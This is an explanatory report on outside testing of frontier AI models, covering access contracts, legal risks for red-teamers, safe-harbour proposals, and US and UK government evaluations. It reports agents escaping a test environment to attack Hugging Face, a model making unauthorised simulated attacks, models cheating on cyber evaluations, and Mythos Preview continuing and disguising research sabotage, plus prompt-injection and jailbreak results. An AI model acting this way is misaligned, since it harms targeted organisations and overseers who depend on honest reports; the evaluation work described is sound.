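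Developers also want to limit what evaluators do with their access. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that forbid evaluators from logging a model's answers to train an imitation, require them to destroy data afterwards, and end their access on a fixed date. Software can enforce the end date, but a developer can't check that an evaluator has deleted every copy of a transcript, so the developer has to trust the evaluator.

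Review before publication is the most contentious term. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on both models, though METR could publish anything based only on information that had since become public without approval. Only an informal understanding protected METR's conclusions about risk. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot had no such right of approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. However, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.

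A developer can also decide how much an investigation covers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell within that week, and the resulting analysis ran to 91 pages.

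Researchers without a special agreement have to accept the same terms of service as every other customer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited jailbreaks and many other kinds of testing. The companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but they apply to researchers too. Midjourney warned that if a customer knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This clause could deter researchers from testing whether an image generator copies protected pictures.

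### What a court can do

If an evaluator breaks a confidentiality agreement, the developer can sue for breach of contract and often for theft of trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement is one such measure, so a developer who gave evaluators access without one might weaken its case against anyone who later stole the same information. A court can order the evaluator to stop and to compensate the developer for its losses. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

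The act does not count reverse engineering as theft, so a tester who works out a model's architecture from its answers may have broken only a contract. It also protects people who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. This protection may not help an evaluator who discovers that a model is dangerous, because building a dangerous model can be legal.

Computer misuse law matters more to people who test without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue. Harrington and Vermeulen report that social media companies have threatened researchers with it. Longpre and colleagues think AI developers could do the same to people who use their models in unintended ways. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI has already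 alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Two American rulings make such a case harder to win. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court held that researchers could use fake accounts to test websites for discrimination without violating the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" approach, under which people entitled to access certain information don't violate the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose.

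By that test, someone who types a jailbreak into their own account has probably broken only the terms of service. Harrington and Vermeulen consider this arguable but not settled, partly because the court didn't decide whether the offense requires getting past a technical barrier. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban would presumably have a weaker defense. US copyright law creates a separate risk because it allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works.

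None of this helps much if the defendant is beyond the reach of the courts. US prosecutors could put a former Google employee on trial for allegedly stealing details of the company's AI data centres because the employee was in the United States. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have used mass automated queries to train its own models on OpenAI's answers. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned API abuse rather than a break-in. OpenAI could sue for breach of its terms, but it would have to collect any damages from a company in China.

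Foreign governments are harder still to sue. American law makes them immune from most lawsuits, although they can lose that immunity by waiving it or engaging in commercial activity. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed an American's suit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his home computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. A government can also override a contract between other parties, as the US did with its export order of June 2026.

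### When breaking an agreement pays

Suppose an outsider thinks only about costs and benefits. They will keep the agreement if

p × F + L > G

Here G is what the breach is worth to them, p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, and L is the expected value of the future access they would lose. They lose that access only if caught, so L is p times the full value of the access, A. The figures in this table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

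| Breach | Gain (G) | Chance of being caught (p) | Penalty (F) | Value of future access (A) | Expected cost (pF + pA) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory gives a rival company confidential training methods | 0.5 | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The same laboratory sells the weights | 50 | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| A foreign intelligence service takes the weights | 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 20 | 10 | No |
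| The same service takes what a restricted interface lets out | 5 | 50% | 0 | 20 | 10 | Yes |

In the first case, the laboratory would gain $500,000 but expects to lose $900,000, so it keeps the secret. It would do so as long as it thought the chance of being caught was more than one in six. Ordinary monitoring might well be enough to convince it of that.

If the laboratory could sell the weights for $50 million, even certain detection would cost it only $3 million. A contractual penalty of $200 million wouldn't help if the laboratory couldn't pay it. The threat of prison might help, and American law allows sentences of up to ten years for stealing trade secrets, but prosecutors would have to prove who did it.

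The intelligence service need not fear the courts, so it can lose only its future access. That access is worth $20 million to the service, and the information it could steal is worth $1 billion, so it would steal even if it were certain to be caught. Better monitoring would tell the developer about the theft without deterring it. Limiting how much the service can take would deter it. If the interface let out only $5 million worth of information, the service would lose more than it gained by stealing.

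The threat of losing access or paying damages deters some researchers less than others. A researcher whose job ends next month has little future access to lose, and the university might have to pay most of the damages. Such threats don't deter accidents, which is why METR worries about calendar entries.

By the same reasoning, contracts and reputation give evaluators little protection against developers. Suppose a developer could gain $1 million by secretly recording an evaluator's test questions and training its next model on them. The evaluator can't inspect the developer's servers, so the chance of catching this might be 1%. To deter the developer, the penalty and the damage to its reputation would together have to exceed $100 million.

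### Independence and the next invitation

The prospect of losing future access discourages leaks, but it also gives developers power over evaluators who have done nothing wrong. METR says that the need for good relations with companies influenced its 2026 pilot, including the option to leave silently and how rarely it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

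An evaluator should drop claims it can't defend. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because the public would benefit from them and few outsiders are better placed than the evaluator to make them. A reader commented on METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Companies need outside evaluators for credibility. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account would have persuaded fewer people than one from outsiders. An outside report is useful to a company only if the public believes the evaluator would have published bad news, so companies have some reason to tolerate METR's criticism. This gives METR some leverage, but it is limited because a company can choose another evaluator or none at all.

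METR protects its credibility partly by refusing payment from the companies it evaluates. It relies mainly on donations and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR defends the current arrangements as a way to develop methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That was a good argument for the first few evaluations, but it becomes weaker as companies and governments start to treat the results as assurance.

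Researchers outside these partnerships have even less security. Longpre and colleagues gathered accounts from people who test AI models through informal conversations. Some said they chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application for access. The accounts came from people who had gone ahead with their research, so they leave out anyone who was frightened off. A speaker presenting the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, said that less elite researchers fear losing their accounts, and perhaps also harming their chances of working at these companies later.

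Such fears also affect which models researchers study. In early 2024, most independent testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's models were popular, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. Researchers could run Llama on their own machines, so they had no account to lose.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

To reduce these fears, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that forbid it.

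The second promise, a technical safe harbour, concerns researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, let anyone it suspended appeal, and reinstate those it had suspended wrongly. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might be "against the interests of our company". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* makes clear that the protection would cover research that exposes a company to criticism.

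In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but both companies reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". That wording lets the company decide whether a researcher stays protected. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

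One objection to both promises is that criminals could pose as researchers. It is weaker against the legal promise, which protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account before it knows who is behind it.

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. Companies could still shut out critics if they chose the vetting bodies, so the proposal would let the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot, help select them. Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI have also relaxed their rules for a single event, the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where participants could access their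 models from secure laptops without being banned for prohibited prompts.

A company can't promise immunity from criminal law. In some countries, a researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but most AI safety testing doesn't fit the usual definition of security research. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act only encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers.

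Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although exactly what these covered remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reports that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside hackers, launched a standard version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Authorisation matters because the CFAA punishes unauthorised access.

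Adoption is voluntary, so the framework doesn't help researchers who study a company that hasn't adopted it. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues were still recommending safe harbour clauses for access agreements, and they found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. A safe harbour protects someone who tests the model available to every customer, but it doesn't oblige the developer to give them access to the model's activations or to a version with reduced safeguards.

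## How the US government tests American and Chinese models

Since 2024, the US government has had voluntary agreements with American developers to test their models before release. It also tests leading Chinese models, which it can do without an agreement because their developers publish the weights. One small centre in the Commerce Department does both kinds of testing. The centre has been renamed twice, and since mid-2026 it has told the public very little.

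### Five voluntary agreements

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Decoder reports that the agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

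On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but said the centre would still make sure that commercial AI was secure. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

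CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The agreements let the government test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards for this testing. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so officials don't have to send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

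By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were of leading models that developers had still not released. As NIST worded it, the total could also include tests of models already on sale, so the number tested before release may be well below 40.

NIST describes grey-box access and doesn't mention access to activations. It also doesn't give the length of a typical test or mention any power to delay or block a release. It presents the tests as a way to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a nerve agent, the developer could fix the problem or release the model anyway. Presumably the developer could also stop sending models to CAISI.

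### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies a larger role in testing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.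 The order requires protections for the developer's secrets, including against leaks by government insiders.

An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days just covers the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum for their most basic access level. But the 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can offer less.

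The definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not count, and the government would then have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it.

The order also states that nothing in its testing provisions authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But the government can still use its powers under other laws to force a model off the market. Less than two weeks after the order, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable both for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

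The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. The administration finished the framework that month but did not publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't check what developers have agreed to provide or what officials are supposed to do when a test goes badly.

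### Closer to the White House

The centre's public reports were already in doubt by then. On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's account that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. That outlet cited several people familiar with the decision.

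The headline links the halt to national security, but the administration's detailed reasons are unclear. Congress began asking about it in August. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to the agency's story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Despite the halt, the centre published an assessment of a Chinese model on 17 July. Either the instruction covered only American models or officials made an exception. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and late that month the July assessment was still the news item on its web page.

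In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In September, Trump began a campaign to call AI "super intelligence", or SI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). By 12 October, the centre had its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House treats SI as simply the president's preferred term. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that the label is part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology.

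On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

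On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They have not so far described a result that was changed, but the administration is trying to improve AI's image and so has an obvious interest in what its testers say.

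Defenders of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By Brundage and colleagues' price estimates, the whole budget would pay for 17 to 33 of the least thorough company audits. Moving closer to the president could also mean that worrying results more quickly reach someone able to act on them. The centre would not have to stop publishing to gain either benefit.

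### Testing Chinese models without permission

DeepSeek has no agreement with CAISI, but the centre can download its main models and run them on machines of its own choosing.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The first report came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public tests and private ones it built with universities and other agencies.

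The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The gap was wider on security. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent, a model that carries out tasks for a user, by feeding it malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party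 narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result is a useful warning to businesses, because the victim of a hijacked agent is its user. The jailbreak figures are less useful for judging how much a model's release helps criminals, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The same is true of gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison.

Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". Such a triumphant statement from a minister might reasonably make readers wonder whether the centre had chosen tests that favoured American companies. The centre's next report on DeepSeek gave them more information to judge this.

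CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on rented cloud GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test. It had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
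|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

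V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on several public tests of science and mathematics. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. These were the two tests whose questions CAISI had reason to think the models had never seen. The scores alone don't show whether V4 did better elsewhere because similar questions had leaked into its training data or because it is weaker at these two kinds of task.

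To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use when students answer questions of differing difficulty. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted abilities to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

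By this measure, V4 was similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models about two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because it includes unseen questions and CAISI fixed the list of tests beforehand. But a single score hides V4's uneven results. The formula assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to solve every task, yet V4 beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics tests.

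CAISI also compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

The July report covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, about four months older. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026).

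Because CAISI held V4's weights, it could test the model for as long as it liked, and DeepSeek could not record the questions or substitute another model. To test closed American models, CAISI normally has to send its questions to machines that somebody else controls, so it can keep its questions safer from DeepSeek than from the developers of those models.

The disadvantage is that the assessment comes after the model's release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the release, and published the assessment nine days later. If it had found a serious danger, it could have warned people, but nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

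### What a secret result is worth to outsiders

An unpublished test of an American model can still be very useful to US officials. They can look at the questions, ask the testers how confident they are, and prepare defences before the model comes out. The executive order also lets officials share assessments with developers, who may learn enough to fix a problem.

Everyone else learns, at most, that a test took place. If the centre stays silent whether a model passes or fails, outsiders can't infer the result from its silence. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance the model was dangerous should still think so after hearing about the test, unless they have reason to believe the developer acted on what the testers found. A developer could also advertise that the government had tested its model, which many customers would probably take as approval.

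Some results should stay secret, including a model's best advice on making a weapon, and so should private test questions. But the V4 report shows how much a government can publish without revealing such things. CAISI described its private software test and gave the scores and margins of error, but withheld the questions. It could do the same for an American model and add which version it tested, for how long and with which safeguards removed. A developer embarrassed by the report might then withdraw from a voluntary agreement, which gives CAISI a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to national security.

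Foreign governments have further grounds for caution. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A European regulator would therefore be unwise to accept the centre's unpublished verdict on an American product, although its measurements may be sound and its published findings on V4's costs and GLM-5.2's security suggest that it does report results favourable to Chinese companies.

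Foreigners can check much of what the US government publishes about Chinese models. Anyone with suitable servers can download V4, repeat the public benchmarks and write new private ones. To check a result about an unreleased American model, they would need their own access to the model. Britain is one of the few countries that have had such access, and NIST lists joint work between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

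## How Britain tests American models before release

Britain is the main example of a country testing another country's AI models before release. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published many of the results.

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It mostly tests whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or break into computers, how models behave when they work unsupervised, and how well their safeguards hold up. It does research and has no regulatory powers.

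### Access by agreement

The British government set up the institute around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should help test powerful new models before and after release, but the agreement was not legally binding. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before release. It has also made agreements with individual companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

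In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to AISI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the US institute planned to work with the British one when giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic under its own agreements with them.

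*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this.

### A test from start to finish

According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute's staff design and review the experiments and draft the report before the developer provides the model, then fill in the results later. They prepare early because the company may be about to release the model, which leaves little time for checking. Preparing early also makes it harder to pick the tests after seeing how the model does.

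Staff use one code name for the company and another for the test. Only people on a named list can see sensitive material.

The developer then gives AISI access to the model. AISI wants grey-box access, which includes both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also includes being able to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the company's own testers.

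For many tests, AISI uses the model as an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in a technical report on a joint test:

1. The testers' software sends the model a text prompt that describes the task, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far.
2. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to list the files on a computer.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back.
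4. The loop continues until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

The testers need only an API for this. The task files stay on their machines, but the developer could record the prompts. AISI says evaluators need guarantees that this won't happen, but doesn't name a company that has given one.

The amount of testing depends on what the first results look like. In 2024, AISI was piloting three tiers, which it called an "ideal end state":

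| Tier | When AISI would use it | Methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To find possible concerns quickly | Automated questions and agent tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2 | If tier 1 shows a relevant jump in ability | Prompts and attacks tailored to the model, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| 3 | If the jump is large or tier 2 raises concerns | Extensive expert probing, sometimes trials of how much the model helps people with a task | Several weeks |

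A model that needed all three tiers could take well over a month to test. AISI was considering doing most of the work on a similar model available earlier, but it didn't yet know how similar the two would have to be.

AISI reports its findings to the developer before release and decides separately what to publish. It has withheld results on biology, but it publishes some findings that a company might not welcome. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

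### Weights and internals

As far as the public record shows, AISI has never held the weights of an unreleased American model or read its activations. The best evidence comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what it had provided.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI helpful-only models, internal guidance on biological misuse and prototypes of its safeguards. AISI could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for such misuse. OpenAI turned off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

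Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers versions of the company's models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and documents about how the safeguards worked and where they had failed. Testers also saw live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests and answers. These scores are internal to Anthropic's product but are not activations of the model being tested.

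Neither company lists weights, activations, gradients or fine-tuning. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by AISI, confirms that AISI had non-public tools and details of safeguards, and mentions no deeper access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model.

AISI has the skills for such work. It has published research on white-box methods, and its software read the activations of GLM-5.1 in the secure-enclave trial. AISI could do much more with closed models if their developers let it.

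The published accounts also don't cover where the models ran or whether the companies kept AISI's questions, and they seldom include how many days AISI had with a model.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published the results of two joint tests in late 2024, when both were still called AI Safety Institutes. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests. The two compared methods and gave the developer their initial findings before release.

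The table shows the share of hacking challenges each model solved, beside the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level, from a set of 47 challenges | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the American challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI warn in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

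The British scores also changed between the tests. The comparison models listed for o1 were the upgraded Sonnet and the three models the institutes had compared it with in the first test. But the best apprentice-level score among them rose from 36% to 46%, on a task set of the same size. Unless AISI left one of them out of the first test, most of the rise must have come from luck or from changes in how AISI ran and scored the tasks. The 10-point rise is larger than Sonnet's 7-point lead in the first test.

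The testers also had to work with an unfinished version of o1. It often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its answers, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The testers adapted their software to help it recover from these mistakes, but they thought a version that used tools better might score higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

Both institutes also tested a version of Sonnet's safeguards and could routinely get past it, as researchers had done with other companies' models. AISI tested Sonnet's abilities in biology too, but didn't publish the results.

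### Mythos Preview and the simulated company

By 2026, AISI needed much harder tests. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. AISI tested the model's hacking ability with separate challenges and with two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

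Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of the expert-level challenges; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. It did not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

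The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended business.

The results may also overstate the model's skill, since AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, so the results could instead understate its skill.

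In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is clearer progress, because no model had done it before.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that such abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

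### Looking for sabotage

AISI also tests whether models would secretly sabotage AI safety research. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this research, so a model that sabotaged it could make later models more dangerous.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which AISI first used on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. A second model plays the user and makes up the computer tools' responses. The tested model's instructions present it as a research assistant inside Anthropic. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the kind of work and whether a user is present. In some, the research would change the tested model itself.

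To make the scenarios look real, the team intercepted the messages that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent from AISI's own computers, and copied its tools and the way it worked. The tested models did little better than chance when asked to tell ordinary tasks in this set-up from AISI's real use of Claude Code. They recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive.

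In 2026, AISI tested unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on an expanded set of 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by either model. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but staff read them and concluded that the grader was mistaken.

In a new test, AISI gave each model the record of a task in which an earlier model had already begun to sabotage the research, and checked whether it would continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos continued, its private reasoning was about sabotage while the work it presented looked harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Mythos therefore continued and disguised the sabotage in about 4.5% of all its tests, while Sonnet 4.6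 and Opus 4.6 did so in well under 0.5%.

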